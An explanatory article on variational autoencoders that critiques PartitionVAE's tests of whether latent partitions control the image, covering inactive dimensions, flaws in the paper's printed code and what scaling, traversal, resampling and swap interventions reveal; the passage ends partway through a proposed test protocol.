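# Testing whether each partition of a variational autoencoder's latent code controls the image, and what inactive latent dimensions reveal

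## What is a latent code, and what does it mean to partition it?

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The list is the latent code, and each number in it is a latent dimension. Kingma and Welling introduced the design in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Researchers use it to generate new images and to look for structure in existing ones. A short code helps with the second use because, if ten numbers are enough to rebuild an image of a digit from several hundred pixels, those numbers probably capture its most important features, such as which digit it is or how far it slants.

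The numbers in the code have no labels. To find out what one of them does, researchers change it by hand, run the second half of the network and look at the resulting picture. Some researchers change a whole group of numbers, called a partition, at once. Sometimes the picture hardly changes. Interpreting that result requires some knowledge of how a VAE produces its code and what its training rewards.

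### From image to code and back

A VAE has an encoder, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder, which turns a code into an image. For example, a VAE with ten latent dimensions could encode a scan of a handwritten 9 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images 28 pixels on a side. The encoder takes in the 784 pixel values and outputs twenty numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension. Each pair describes a bell curve. The mean is the encoder's best estimate of that dimension's value for this 9, and σ sets how much noise the model will add to it.

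The model then draws one value per dimension. It takes a random number ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and computes

z = μ + σε

The decoder produces an image from the ten values of z alone. Strictly, Kingma and Welling's decoder outputs a probability distribution over images, and the image people see is usually the centre of that distribution.

Writing the random draw as μ + σε lets standard gradient methods adjust the encoder even though the draw is random, because μ and σ enter through ordinary addition and multiplication. Kingma and Welling found that a single draw per image was enough when they trained on batches of 100.

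The noise also limits how much information a dimension can carry. If two images have means of 0.3 and 0.4 in some dimension, and σ is 0.9 for both, their draws overlap almost completely, and no decoder could reliably tell the two images apart using that dimension alone. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes each latent dimension as a noisy channel for this reason. A dimension can transmit more only if the encoder moves the means of different images further apart or makes σ smaller, and training penalizes both.

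### The training objective

Training minimises a loss with two parts. The reconstruction error measures how badly the rebuilt image matches the original. The KL term penalises each dimension for departing from the prior, a distribution that the designers fix in advance and that is usually a standard normal in every dimension. In words:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL term

In symbols, for one image x and a code with J dimensions:

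L(x) = −E[ln p(x|z)] + β × Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ|x) ‖ p(zⱼ)), with j running from 1 to J

Here q(zⱼ|x) is the encoder's bell curve for dimension j, p(zⱼ) is the prior, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder gives to the original image when it receives the code z, and E is an average over random draws of z. Kingma and Welling leave out the β and reverse the signs, so their version is maximised.

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is the average of ln q − ln p over draws from q. For a bell curve measured against the standard normal, Kingma and Welling worked out the average exactly. The −ln p part averages to ½ ln 2π + ½(μ² + σ²), and the ln q part to −½ ln 2π − ½(1 + ln σ²). Adding them gives the cost of one dimension for one image:

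KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The cost is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which is the prior itself, and positive everywhere else.

Suppose the encoder, given the handwritten 9, outputs μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 for dimension 3. The KL divergence from the standard normal prior is then ½(2.25 + 0.04 + 3.22 − 1), or about 2.25 nats. Roughly half of that comes from the mean being away from zero and half from the small σ. If the encoder outputs μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.99 for dimension 7, the divergence is only ½(0.0004 + 0.9801 + 0.0201 − 1), or about 0.0003 nats. Dimension 7 also carries almost no information about the image, since the decoder receives what is in effect a fresh random number.

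A nat is a unit of information, like the bit, but defined with natural logarithms instead of base 2. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. So 2.25 nats is about 3.25 bits, enough to pick out one of nine or ten equally likely options. In the formula, once σ is small, halving it adds close to 0.69 nats, or one bit.

Burgess and colleagues tested how much of an image can be rebuilt from a given number of nats. They used dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on a black background that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. They gave a simplified model the true value of each factor, passed those values through noisy channels, and gradually raised the total number of nats allowed. At 3.1 nats, the rebuilt images had only the position right. Size was also right at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. This order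 makes sense when error is measured pixel by pixel, because a shape drawn in the wrong place gets many more pixels wrong than a slightly rotated one, which still mostly overlaps the original.

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) later introduced the weight β. The aim was to rebuild the images as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a fixed limit. Turning that constraint into a penalty multiplies the KL term by β. Setting β = 1 gives Kingma and Welling's model. At β = 4, dimension 3 in the example adds about 9 to the loss, so using it that way lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 9. Higgins and colleagues used values from 5, for pictures of chairs, to 250, for photographs of celebrities. They also warned that the rebuilt images can lose fine detail when β is high, because less information gets through the latent code.

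### Mean code and sampled code

Each image has a mean code, which is the list of μ values, and a sampled code, which is the list of z values with the noise included. A researcher's choice between them matters because the mean code for a given image is always the same, while the sampled code changes with every draw.

For dimension 3 in the example, draws of ε = 0.5 and ε = −1.2 give sampled values of 1.60 and 1.26, both fairly near the mean of 1.5. The same draws in dimension 7 give 0.52 and −1.17, although the mean is 0.02. Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, describe this pattern across whole datasets. Where a dimension is in use for every image, its mean and sampled values have nearly the same distribution. Where it is inactive, meaning that it stays at the prior for every image, the mean code is almost constant and the sampled code is almost pure noise. (Readers who go to their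 paper should know that they write σ for the variance, which is σ² here.)

During training, the decoder receives only sampled codes. Afterwards, most people use the mean code as the model's description of an image, but the two codes can behave differently. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, measured how strongly latent dimensions depend on one another in several kinds of VAE. As they strengthened the penalty, the dependence generally fell in the sampled code and rose in the mean code. The one exception was a method that directly penalises correlations in the mean code.

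Bonheme and Grzes traced most of the disagreement to inactive dimensions. The mean of an inactive dimension still varies slightly from image to image, and correlation ignores the size of that variation. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) reports that in inactive dimensions, the means for different classes of image differ by around 0.01, while the noise has a variance of about 1. A statistical test can detect a difference that small in the mean code, but in the sampled code the noise hides it. Two tests of the same dimension can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because one used μ and the other used z.

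### What a partition is

A partition is a fixed group of latent dimensions that researchers treat as a unit. Partitions do not overlap, and together they make up the whole code. *PartitionVAE* (Sheriff and Pai, 2023) splits a ten-dimensional code for MNIST into groups of 4, 3 and 3, and a twenty-dimensional code for images from table tennis video games into groups of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Sheriff and Pai wanted to make the code easier to understand. In an ordinary VAE, dimensions 4 and 5 may be unrelated, so a person has to examine every number separately and then work out which ones belong together. They hoped that each partition would gather related features, such as the look of the table in one and the players or the ball in another. A reader could then inspect a few meaningful groups instead of twenty unnamed numbers. Groups also suit properties that take more than one number to describe,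 such as a position in a flat image, which takes two.

In this model, the encoder's wiring defines the partitions. The early layers process the whole image together. Each partition then has its own small networks, which produce the means and (log) variances for its dimensions and share no connections with the other partitions. The decoder takes in the full code. The partitions are therefore separate for only a short part of the network, so each can receive information about any part of the image, and the decoder can combine them in any way.

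The loss has no term for the groups. Sheriff and Pai trained with a weighted sum of reconstruction error and the KL term, as in any other VAE. They gave the reconstruction error a weight several orders of magnitude larger than the KL term's, which has the same effect as a small β. However, mean squared error can be small to begin with, and the ratio of the weights does not translate directly into a β on Higgins and colleagues' scale.

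The training loss does not depend on how the latent code is partitioned. Its KL term is a sum over single dimensions, so ten dimensions give the same total whether they are grouped as 4 + 3 + 3 or as 5 + 5. The reconstruction error depends only on the finished image. If one model encodes a digit's slant entirely in its first partition and another spreads it across all three, the two get the same loss as long as they reconstruct images equally well with the same total KL. Training therefore does not favor the model that keeps slant in one partition.

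The objective does influence how a VAE uses single dimensions, because each has its own noise level and its own penalty. Burgess and colleagues hypothesised that this encourages a VAE to encode factors that matter to different degrees, such as position and size, in separate dimensions. Their argument does not extend to groups of three or four dimensions that a designer chose in advance. Even for single dimensions the influence is limited, since Locatello and colleagues proved that without further assumptions about the model and the data, a separated code and a thoroughly mixed one can produce the same distribution of images.

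If partitions end up with distinct roles, the cause must be the network's architecture, the data or chance in a particular training run. Researchers need to test for these roles, usually with an intervention in which they change chosen dimensions, hold the rest fixed and decode the result.

### Encoder and decoder: two separate questions

Saying that a latent dimension "does something" can mean either that the encoder puts information about the image into it or that the decoder's output changes when its value changes.

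We can answer the encoder question by running many images through the encoder and checking whether the dimension varies with the image by more than its own noise. This test doesn't use the decoder. The average KL term is a useful guide, but it is only an upper limit on the information the dimension carries about the image. If the encoder gave μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 for every image, the KL term would be 2.25 nats, but the dimension would convey nothing because it couldn't distinguish one image from another. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) use the fact that the information exactly equals the average KL term minus the KL divergence between the prior and the distribution of codes pooled across all images. In this example both quantities are 2.25 nats, so the information is zero.

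Answering the question about the decoder requires an intervention, and the encoder mainly supplies the starting code. In the example of the constant dimension, setting the value to −3 might change the decoder's output drastically. The decoder never received such a value in training, so training did not constrain its output there.

Training pushes the encoder and decoder towards using the same dimensions. When the encoder leaves a dimension at the prior, the decoder receives a new random number there each time. Responding to that number would distort the picture at random and raise the reconstruction error, so the decoder learns to ignore it. Once the decoder ignores a dimension, any information the encoder puts there adds nats to the KL term without improving the reconstruction.

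But the push takes time, and the answers can differ along the way. He et al. use "inference collapse" to mean that the encoder outputs the prior for every input. They use "model collapse" to mean that the decoder's output does not depend on the code. In that case, an image gives no information about which code produced it, so using Bayes' rule to infer the code from the image just returns the prior.

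He and colleagues trained a VAE with a single latent dimension on artificial sequences of symbols and followed 500 held-out examples. Both failures were present at the start. The decoder then began to use the dimension for some examples while the encoder's means stayed near zero, but later the decoder stopped using it too. The run ended in posterior collapse, where the encoder's output matches the prior whatever the input. This shows that the two answers can differ, so a measurement of one half of a VAE cannot simply replace a measurement of the other. It doesn't show how often they differ in image models, because the data were not images and the decoder was of a type especially prone to collapse.

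## What happened when each partition was scaled in turn?

To test each partition in their model, Sheriff and Pai encoded an image, multiplied every number in that partition by the same factor, left the other partitions alone and decoded the result. On handwritten digits, each of the three partitions changed the picture in a way that was easy to describe. On images from table tennis games, one partition changed the contrast, another changed the blank margin around the picture, and a third had almost no effect. They judged these effects by eye on sample images and did not measure their size.

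### The network

Sheriff and Pai's model, the PVAE, starts with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each part matches each filter. A linear layer then computes one number per latent dimension, ten in the MNIST model, each a weighted sum of all the filter outputs. Sheriff and Pai included this layer so that the units could share a little information and each kind of information could end up in a partition of a suitable size.

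The numbers then pass into the partitions' separate small networks, each of which returns as many numbers as it receives. According to the paper's text, every partition has one set of layers for its means and another for its log variances. The decoder's first layer mixes all ten values again before later layers build the image.

The pair had little access to fast processors, so they made the decoder produce a smaller image than the encoder received. For MNIST, the output was 14 by 14 pixels instead of 28 by 28. They enlarged the output to full size before comparing it with the original. They also added a little random noise to the training images.

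### Three partitions and one handwritten 9

Sheriff and Pai trained the MNIST model for 25 epochs, or passes through the training images. Its rebuilt digits resembled the originals but were blurrier, which they put down to the halved resolution. They then took a test image of a 9 and scaled down one partition at a time:

- Scaling down the first partition (four dimensions) unravelled the 9 and added a tail, which made it a 2.
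- Scaling down the second (three dimensions) separated the top of the 9, which made it look like a 4.
- Scaling down the third (three dimensions) unravelled the 9 without adding a tail, which made it a 7.

They took the three different digits as "evidence that the partitions operate independently of each other". The images show that the partitions have distinct effects on this 9. Independence is a stronger claim, because it means that one partition has the same effect whatever values the others hold. Testing it would require scaling two partitions together and comparing the result with the two separate changes, or repeating the test on many images, since the first partition might add a tail to this 9 but do something unrelated to a 3. The paper's descriptions suggest some overlap, because scaling either the first or the third partition unravels the digit.

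Scaling any of the three partitions changed which digit the image showed, so the result also falls short of the hope that each partition would gather related features. If one partition had held the digit's identity and another its slant, scaling the slant partition would have made the 9 lean differently but remain a 9.

A bigger problem is that Sheriff and Pai did not run the same test on a model without partitions. They say their MNIST model gave results similar to those of an ordinary VAE with a longer code, but they give no figures and leave a proper comparison to future work.

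The closest thing to a control is an experiment by Ngo, Laabid and colleagues (2022) in *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models*. They trained an ordinary VAE and several variants on MNIST, using 32-dimensional codes without partitions of this kind. For each model trained without labels, they drew random codes from the prior until the decoder produced a 9, then moved one dimension of that code at a time through a range of values. In all of these models, digits and handwriting styles changed together, whichever dimension they moved.

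Changing a single number in an unpartitioned code can therefore turn a 9 into another digit, and changing three or four at once would presumably do so at least as easily. Ngo and colleagues' test differs from the PVAE test in that they started from a generated 9 instead of an encoded one and used traversals instead of scaling. Their result still removes most of the support that the MNIST result seemed to give to partitioning, because scaling three arbitrary groups of dimensions in turn in an ordinary VAE might well produce three different digits too.

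*Efficient Flow Matching using Latent Variables* (2025) describes a similar effect with an unpartitioned code of 20 dimensions. Changing some dimensions altered the style of a 3, while changing others, such as dimension 9 or 19, produced a different digit. This is weaker support because a separate image generator, guided by the VAE's code, produced the images.

### Table tennis

The second test used table tennis images from Sports10, a collection of sports game images that Trivedi, Liapis and Yannakakis assembled for *Contrastive Learning of Generalized Game Representations* (2021) to study how well models work on unfamiliar games. The collection has 10,000 table tennis images from 18 games. Sheriff and Pai took about 1,000 of them, 900 for training and 100 for validation, and trained the twenty-dimensional model, with its six partitions, for 50 epochs.

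The model could rebuild things that stay still, such as the table, the net and the surroundings, but it was much worse at things that move. In one example the paddle was missing, and in another the player stood in the centre although the original image had him on the right. When the camera viewed the table from a very oblique angle, the output was unrecognisable.

The paper shows the effect of scaling three of the six partitions:

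| Partition | Dimensions | Effect of scaling |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Higher values greatly increased the contrast and left the rest fairly stable |
| Second | 5 | Higher values added a horizontal margin, like the letterboxing in some of the games |
| Third | 4 | Little or no visible effect, even with large amounts of scaling |

The paper shows no images for the partitions of 3, 2 and 1. According to its conclusion, a large portion of the partitions either had no major effect or changed too much of the image to interpret easily. The contrast and letterboxing results are therefore the clearest cases and may not be typical.

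Sheriff and Pai read the third partition as a sign that the model had learned an inefficient representation. They reasoned that every part of the code should ideally affect the output, especially when the model cannot fully rebuild its input. This model was failing to draw players and paddles while four of the twenty numbers in its code seemed to have no effect.

This is a reasonable suspicion, but the scaling test cannot establish that the partition was empty. Scaling multiplies existing values, so a dimension that happens to be near zero for the chosen image hardly changes. The paper also doesn't report the KL term for each dimension. Values near zero in all four dimensions would have shown that the encoder put almost nothing into the partition. Without them, we have only weak evidence about the decoder and none about the encoder. Even if the partition was empty, it might be capacity the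 model didn't need rather than capacity it wasted.

The most convincing cause that Sheriff and Pai propose is that these games have few moving parts. A model can draw the average scene for each game and still achieve a low mean squared error, because a paddle or a ball covers so few pixels. Picking out one of 18 games takes at most ln 18, or about 2.9 nats, not much more than the 2.25 nats for a single well-used dimension in the earlier example. A model that recognised the game and drew its usual screen would therefore need only a small part of a twenty-dimensional code.

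The validation images would not expose this shortcut because they came from a random split. The 900 training images covered 18 games, about 50 images per game, so nearly every validation game probably also appeared in the training set. The PVAE may have told games apart only because it had learned a handful of familiar scenes. Trivedi and colleagues avoided this overlap in their own experiments by keeping whole games out of the training set.

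Sheriff and Pai also suggest that the encoder and decoder were too simple, that the images were too small, and that the model needed longer training. They propose changing the loss to penalise a model that draws the same picture for every image of a game. Their account of training time is inconsistent. They write in the results section that the training and validation losses had plateaued after 50 epochs, but in the section on further research they write that the loss never converged and kept falling. There they also interpret a test loss below the training loss as a sign that the model had more to learn, though the noise in the training images could explain at least part of that gap.

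They tried removing the downsampling, making the code longer or shorter, and training on a single game. Without downsampling, the model took twice as long to train and did not match the original's results. Many of the variants reached a lower loss, but most still produced blurry images that averaged out the differences within a game, and none made the code easier to interpret.

They couldn't have learned much about the partitions from a lower loss anyway. In *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (2021), two VAEs differed only in their random starting weights, yet only one learned an almost perfectly disentangled code. Such models can end with similar losses. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports markedly different encoding patterns from different random seeds, in both plain VAEs and β-VAEs.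 In one analysis in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the training objective and the strength of its penalty together explained 59% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

None of these three works studied partitions like those in the PVAE, but the same caution applies because Sheriff and Pai describe scaling results for only one trained model per dataset. In a second run, another partition might have controlled contrast, or a different partition might have been idle.

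### The code in the appendix

The paper's appendix includes the model's code, but not the code for training it or scaling its partitions. The model's code differs from the description in the text, and some details weaken the case that the partitions did anything.

Neural networks normally have a nonlinear function between one linear layer and the next. Without it, two linear layers amount to one, just as doubling a number and then tripling it amounts to multiplying by six. In the printed code, the partition networks contain only linear layers, and they come straight after the linear layer that mixes everything. Write h for the list of filter outputs, Wₖ and bₖ for the part of the mixing layer that feeds partition k, and Bₖ and cₖ for the combined effect of that partition's own layers. The means in partition k are then

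μₖ = Bₖ(Wₖh + bₖ) + cₖ = (BₖWₖ)h + (Bₖbₖ + cₖ)

The right-hand side is a single linear layer applied to all the filter outputs. An otherwise identical network without the partition layers could compute the same means, so the partitions do not limit what each group of dimensions can hold. The extra layers might still affect training, but this influence is much weaker than the one Sheriff and Pai had in mind. The earlier model they name as closest to their aim, oi-VAE, has stronger constraints. It uses a separate generator for each group of observed variables and a prior that favours sparse connections (*Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis*, 2018).

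The code also builds the mean network and the log-variance network of each partition from the same layer objects. Dive into Deep Learning's *Parameter Management*, a textbook chapter, demonstrates that a layer used in two places has one shared set of weights. The two networks therefore give identical outputs, and ln σ² = μ in every dimension. A mean of −3 comes with a σ of about 0.22, while a mean of 3 comes with a σ of about 4.5. The encoder can send a precise value only by making the mean negative. The cost of a dimension becomes

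KL = ½(μ² + e^μ − μ − 1)

This is still zero at μ = 0, where σ = 1, so a dimension can still settle at the prior.

Another possible fault is that the partition networks were not trained. The code stores them in ordinary Python lists. PyTorch, the software library that Sheriff and Pai used, has a special list type called *ModuleList*, which registers layers properly, according to its documentation. According to a reply in the forum thread *Not wrapping list of layers with a nn.ModuleList still trains the layer*, layers in an ordinary list take part in the computation, but the optimizer, which adjusts the weights, does not update them unless the programmer adds them by hand.

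If the training script did not do that, the partition networks kept their random starting weights throughout. The mixing layer before them could have learned to compensate, so the model could still have produced good digits. But if a partition's random weights happened to shrink their inputs a lot, that partition would have been harder to use. The idle partition in the table tennis model could then have been an accident of the starting weights and had little to do with table tennis.

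The printed function for decoding a code adds fresh noise every time it runs, and the paper doesn't say whether the scaled images came from this function. If they did, decoding the same 9 twice without scaling would also have given two different pictures, so some of the change that Sheriff and Pai attributed to scaling could be noise. For the idle partition, an image that stayed the same despite both large scaling and new random values would be somewhat better evidence that the decoder was ignoring those four dimensions.

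## What does each way of changing a partition test?

Each intervention holds the other partitions fixed and changes the partition being tested, but interventions differ in the new values they use. The choice of values matters most when the image stays the same, because some interventions barely change the image even when the decoder relies heavily on the partition.

| Intervention | New values in the partition | What stays fixed within it | Question it answers |
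|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The old values times one factor | The ratios between the values | Does the picture change if this image's values grow or shrink together? |
| Setting to zero | Zero in every dimension | Nothing | Does this picture depend on the partition being away from the centre of the prior? |
| Traversal | A series of values in one dimension, commonly from −3 to 3 | The other dimensions | Does the decoder respond to this dimension anywhere in the range? |
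| Resampling | Random draws from the prior, or values from other images' codes | Nothing | Does the decoder respond to ordinary variation in the partition? |
| Swap | The values from one chosen image, which receives the old values in return | Nothing | Does the partition carry a visible difference between these two images? |

*Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) describes an ideal case in which changing one part of the code changes only one property of the image, such as its lighting. Its idea of an intervention comes from causal inference, where intervening on a variable means setting its value regardless of the distribution it normally follows. A researcher can therefore try any value, including values that the decoder never received in training.

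### Scaling

Scaling by a factor s moves a latent dimension from z to sz, which is a step of (s − 1)z. Suppose the decoder's slope is g, meaning that one pixel changes by g for each unit of change in that dimension. To first order, which means treating the decoder as a straight line near the starting code,

change in the pixel ≈ (s − 1) × g × z

The result depends as much on the current value of z as on the slope. A dimension whose value is near zero barely changes the image, however steep the slope is.

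Suppose a decoder has a single output, 2a + 3b, and an image has a = 1 and b = 0.01, which gives an output of 2.03. Tripling a raises the output by 4, while tripling b raises it by only 0.06 because b starts near zero. Tripling therefore makes b look almost irrelevant, although the decoder is more sensitive to b than to a. Setting b to 3 raises the output by 8.97.

In a partition with several dimensions, the effects add up to (s − 1)(g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …), and the terms can cancel. For example, if a pixel equals a − b and both values are 1, scaling both by the same factor leaves the pixel at zero, although changing either value alone would alter it.

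Scaling also tests very little of a partition. Multiplying its five numbers by a common factor moves the code along one line through the origin and leaves the four perpendicular directions untested. For example, if two dimensions hold an object's horizontal and vertical position, with zero meaning the centre, scaling can move an object in the top right corner along the diagonal but never to the top left.

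Large factors cause the opposite problem. A draw from a five-dimensional standard normal has a typical length of √5, or about 2.2, and multiplying it by 5 raises that to about 11. Fewer than one draw in a trillion trillion from the prior would be that long, so the decoder was not trained on such codes. The contrast effect in the table tennis model may come partly from this. Very large inputs tend to push a decoder's outputs to extremes, making light pixels lighter and dark pixels darker, even if the partition has nothing to do with contrast in ordinary images. Sheriff and Pai could have checked this by comparing the partition's values in high-contrast and low-contrast games.

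### Setting to zero

Setting a partition to zero is the same as scaling it by zero, so it also hardly changes values that are already near zero. It avoids very long codes, but zero is not a neutral value. In the position example, it would put the object in the centre, which is a position like any other.

Zero may also lie in a gap between the codes of real images. When the β-VAEs in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* encoded discrete features such as shape, the values formed several clusters instead of one bell curve. Even without clusters, the values in a partition are rarely all near zero. Only about one in 650 draws from a five-dimensional standard normal distribution falls within 0.5 of the origin.

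This intervention is more useful on a whole test set than on one picture. Clapham and colleagues describe a test in which Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov removed all the dimensions they had classed as inactive. The log-likelihood of held-out images, which measures how probable the model makes them, changed by less than 0.06 nats. This is good evidence that the model did not need those dimensions, because an effect on a minority of the images would have contributed to the average.

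### Traversal

A traversal doesn't depend on the current value, so it would have exposed the steep slope of b in the example. A null result is also more informative, because the decoder has to be flat over a whole range of values. *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025) reports a clear null result for two of the less active dimensions in a ten-dimensional model, which gave nearly identical outputs at every value tested. But the other dimensions were held at default values, and these two might have an effect at other settings.

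Averaging over many starting images deals with that objection. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, moved each dimension from −3 to 3 and averaged the change in the output over the dataset. The test failed on one of their models, a VQ-VAE, which picks its codes from a fixed list of vectors instead of a continuous range. The VQ-VAE scored 0.166 on dSprites, compared with 8.231 for an ordinary VAE. But it had the lowest reconstruction error of the six models, so its decoder must have been using the code. Roy and colleagues attribute the low score to applying a continuous intervention to a discrete code.

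The fixed range can mislead in an ordinary VAE too. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, point out that some dimensions vary much less than others. If a dimension has a variance of 0.01, its standard deviation is 0.1, and a value of 3 lies 30 standard deviations from the mean. (They write 300, but their own numbers give 30.) A big change in the image at that value may only show how the decoder behaves on unfamiliar codes.

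Their alternative traversal starts at the image's mean and moves up to three "effective" standard deviations in each direction. The effective standard deviation is either the spread of the means across the dataset or the encoder's typical noise level, whichever is larger. In an inactive dimension, the noise level is larger, at about 1, so the traversal still covers the range of values the decoder received in training.

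The same straight-line approximation gives the size of the correction. If the starting value is near zero, a traversal from −3 to 3 has an average step of 1.5. When the effective standard deviation is 0.1, the calibrated traversal has an average step of 0.15, so the fixed range makes the dimension look ten times as influential. The correction is much smaller in a VAE whose codes, pooled over all images, match the standard normal prior. The variance of the means and the variance of the noise then add to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. If the noise level is similar for every image, the effective standard deviation is therefore at least about 0.7. Calibration matters most when training has left the codes much narrower than the prior, which can happen in a model with a very small weight on the KL term, like the PVAE.

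Even a calibrated traversal moves only one dimension at a time, while a partition may use several together. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, trained a β-VAE with 24 dimensions on computer-drawn scenes of coloured objects in a room. Dimensions 16 and 22 together encoded the floor colour, and their values formed ten clusters, one for each colour. The colours that appear as dimension 16 changes therefore depend on the value of dimension 22. Someone who looked at only one traversal could easily misjudge what the pair does.

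### Resampling and swaps

Resampling changes all the dimensions in a partition at once. Drawing the new values from the prior is simple, but if the codes in a partition form clusters, many draws will fall between the clusters. Copying the whole partition from another image's code avoids this. If the researcher instead takes each value from a different image, the partition can contain a combination that the encoder would never produce.

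Even an intact block can clash with the rest of the code. Leeb and his co-authors replace one dimension at a time with a value from the pooled codes of the data, and show how this can move a code out of the region that real images occupy, even though each number in it is ordinary. In one of their experiments, codes halfway along a straight line between two images decoded to blurry scenes with unrealistic shadows. But in the floor-colour example, codes well outside the clusters still decoded to sensible images, so an unusual code isn't always a problem.

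A few draws can also miss rare classes. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* (2026) describes regions for different classes, separated by walls where the encoder's distributions for the classes overlap. Rare classes can end up in small, compressed islands or inside a wall. Ten random draws, or one line through the space, could easily miss an island.

A swap is closely related to resampling from other images, but the researcher chooses the other image and can compare the result with it. In *Dual Swap Disentangling*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2018) encode images A and B, exchange one part of the two codes and decode both hybrids. If the partition holds colour and A is red while B is blue, A's code with B's part should decode to an image that looks like A in blue. This is stronger evidence than an unspecified change, because the researcher can predict the result. Researchers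 use the same idea inside other neural networks and call it activation patching, which the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes as replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation saved from another.

If two images are both red, swapping their colour partitions should change nothing. Feng and colleagues rely on this in training, where they reward the model for rebuilding both originals after swapping a part that encodes a shared attribute. A swap with no visible effect may therefore only mean that the two images agree on whatever the partition holds, so researchers need to test many pairs, including pairs that differ in as many ways as possible.

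### Mean code or sampled code?

These interventions can all start from either the mean code or the sampled code, and the choice can determine the result of scaling. Bonheme and Grzes plotted one inactive dimension of a β-VAE for 10,000 dSprites images. Its means stayed between about −0.02 and 0.03, while its sampled values spread like a standard normal distribution, with some close to 4.

Scaling the largest of those means by 5 moves it from 0.03 to 0.15. The decoder has learned to ignore much larger random values in that dimension, usually between −2 and 2, so a null result is almost guaranteed. That result is weak evidence about the decoder, because a step of 0.12 could easily go unnoticed even in a dimension that the decoder uses.

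Scaling a sampled value of 1.2 by 2.5 takes it to 3. If the image still doesn't change after this much larger step, that is better evidence that the decoder ignores the dimension. No change across a traversal from −3 to 3 is better evidence still, because that range covers nearly all the noise the decoder received in training.

The encoder's noise also sets a minimum useful step in active dimensions. Leeb and colleagues explain that training pushes the decoder to rebuild the same image from every noisy draw around the mean, so the decoder learns to filter out differences of about the size of the noise. In the earlier example, dimension 3 had a mean of 1.5 and a σ of 0.2. Scaling it by 1.1 moves it by 0.15, which is less than the noise, so the effect may well be small or invisible.

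An experiment that starts from a sampled code has to use the same random draw before and after the intervention, because a new draw slightly changes every dimension, including those in the partitions that should stay fixed.

### Why one image is not enough

Some dimensions, called mixed, carry information about some images and stay at the prior for others. In the same β-VAE, Bonheme and Grzes found a dimension whose means were widely spread but had a sharp peak at zero. They think the peak probably comes from the images for which the dimension is inactive.

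A dimension might encode the position of the ball in a table tennis game only when a ball is on the screen. For an image without a ball, the encoder outputs a mean near zero and a σ near 1, so scaling the mean does nothing. A traversal from the same image might also do nothing. During training, the decoder received random noise in this dimension whenever the rest of the code described a scene without a ball, so training favored ignoring the dimension in such scenes. A better intervention would not help in this case, and the researcher needs an image with a ball.

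The number of images needed depends on how rare the active cases are. If a dimension is active for 10% of images, a test on one random image has a 90% chance of missing it. That chance falls to about 4% (0.9³⁰) with thirty images and 0.5% with fifty.

### The idle table tennis partition

Sheriff and Pai scaled the third partition of their table tennis model and saw little or no change. At least six explanations fit that result. To distinguish between these explanations, Sheriff and Pai would have needed to record μ and σ in the partition's four dimensions for all 100 validation images, then run traversals or resampling on many of those images.

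| Explanation | μ and σ | Traversals and resampling |
|---|---|---|
| All four dimensions are inactive | μ near 0 and σ near 1 for every image | No effect on any image |
| The values were near zero for the chosen image | μ near 0 but σ small for that image; μ varies across images | Clear effect, including on that image |
| The dimensions are mixed | μ near 0 and σ near 1 for that image but not for others | Effect on other images |
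| The effects of the four dimensions cancelled | μ well away from 0 for that image, σ small | Effect when one dimension moves alone |
| The decoder ignores information that the encoder supplies | μ varies across images, σ small | No effect on any image |
| The effect was too small to see | μ varies across images | Small but repeatable change in the pixels |

The shared layers in the model's printed code make the second explanation less likely. If Sheriff and Pai ran the code as printed, a mean of 0 always came with a σ of 1, so the encoder could not have given the chosen image a precise value near zero.

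The last explanation in the table deserves more attention than it usually gets when people judge a null result by eye. If a partition shifted a faint smudge where the paddle should be, it would seem to have no effect in a small picture.

### A test protocol

A convincing test needs a noise baseline, which is the amount of change when the partition's information about the image stays the same. Clapham and colleagues built one for a different measurement, the entropy of a dimension's means. They applied their estimator 5,000 times to artificial dimensions that carried no information, some nearly constant and others random noise on the same scale as a real inactive dimension. They used the 95th percentile of the results as the cut-off because the maximum keeps growing with the number of draws.

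The researcher can also test a partition by its effect on the decoded image, keeping the other partitions at their means, drawing new encoder noise in the partition under test, and recording how much the image changes. In an inactive partition, the encoder's output is practically the same as the prior, so drawing new encoder noise and resampling from the prior should change the image by the same amount. In a partition that the decoder uses, resampling from the prior should change the image clearly more than new encoder noise does.

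The steps below combine this baseline with the interventions above:

1. Encode a few hundred held-out images and record μ and σ for every dimension. If the data come from several games, keep some whole games out of training.
2. Choose at least 50 of these images at random. Add some for which the partition's means are furthest from zero, and analyse them separately because they are not a random sample.
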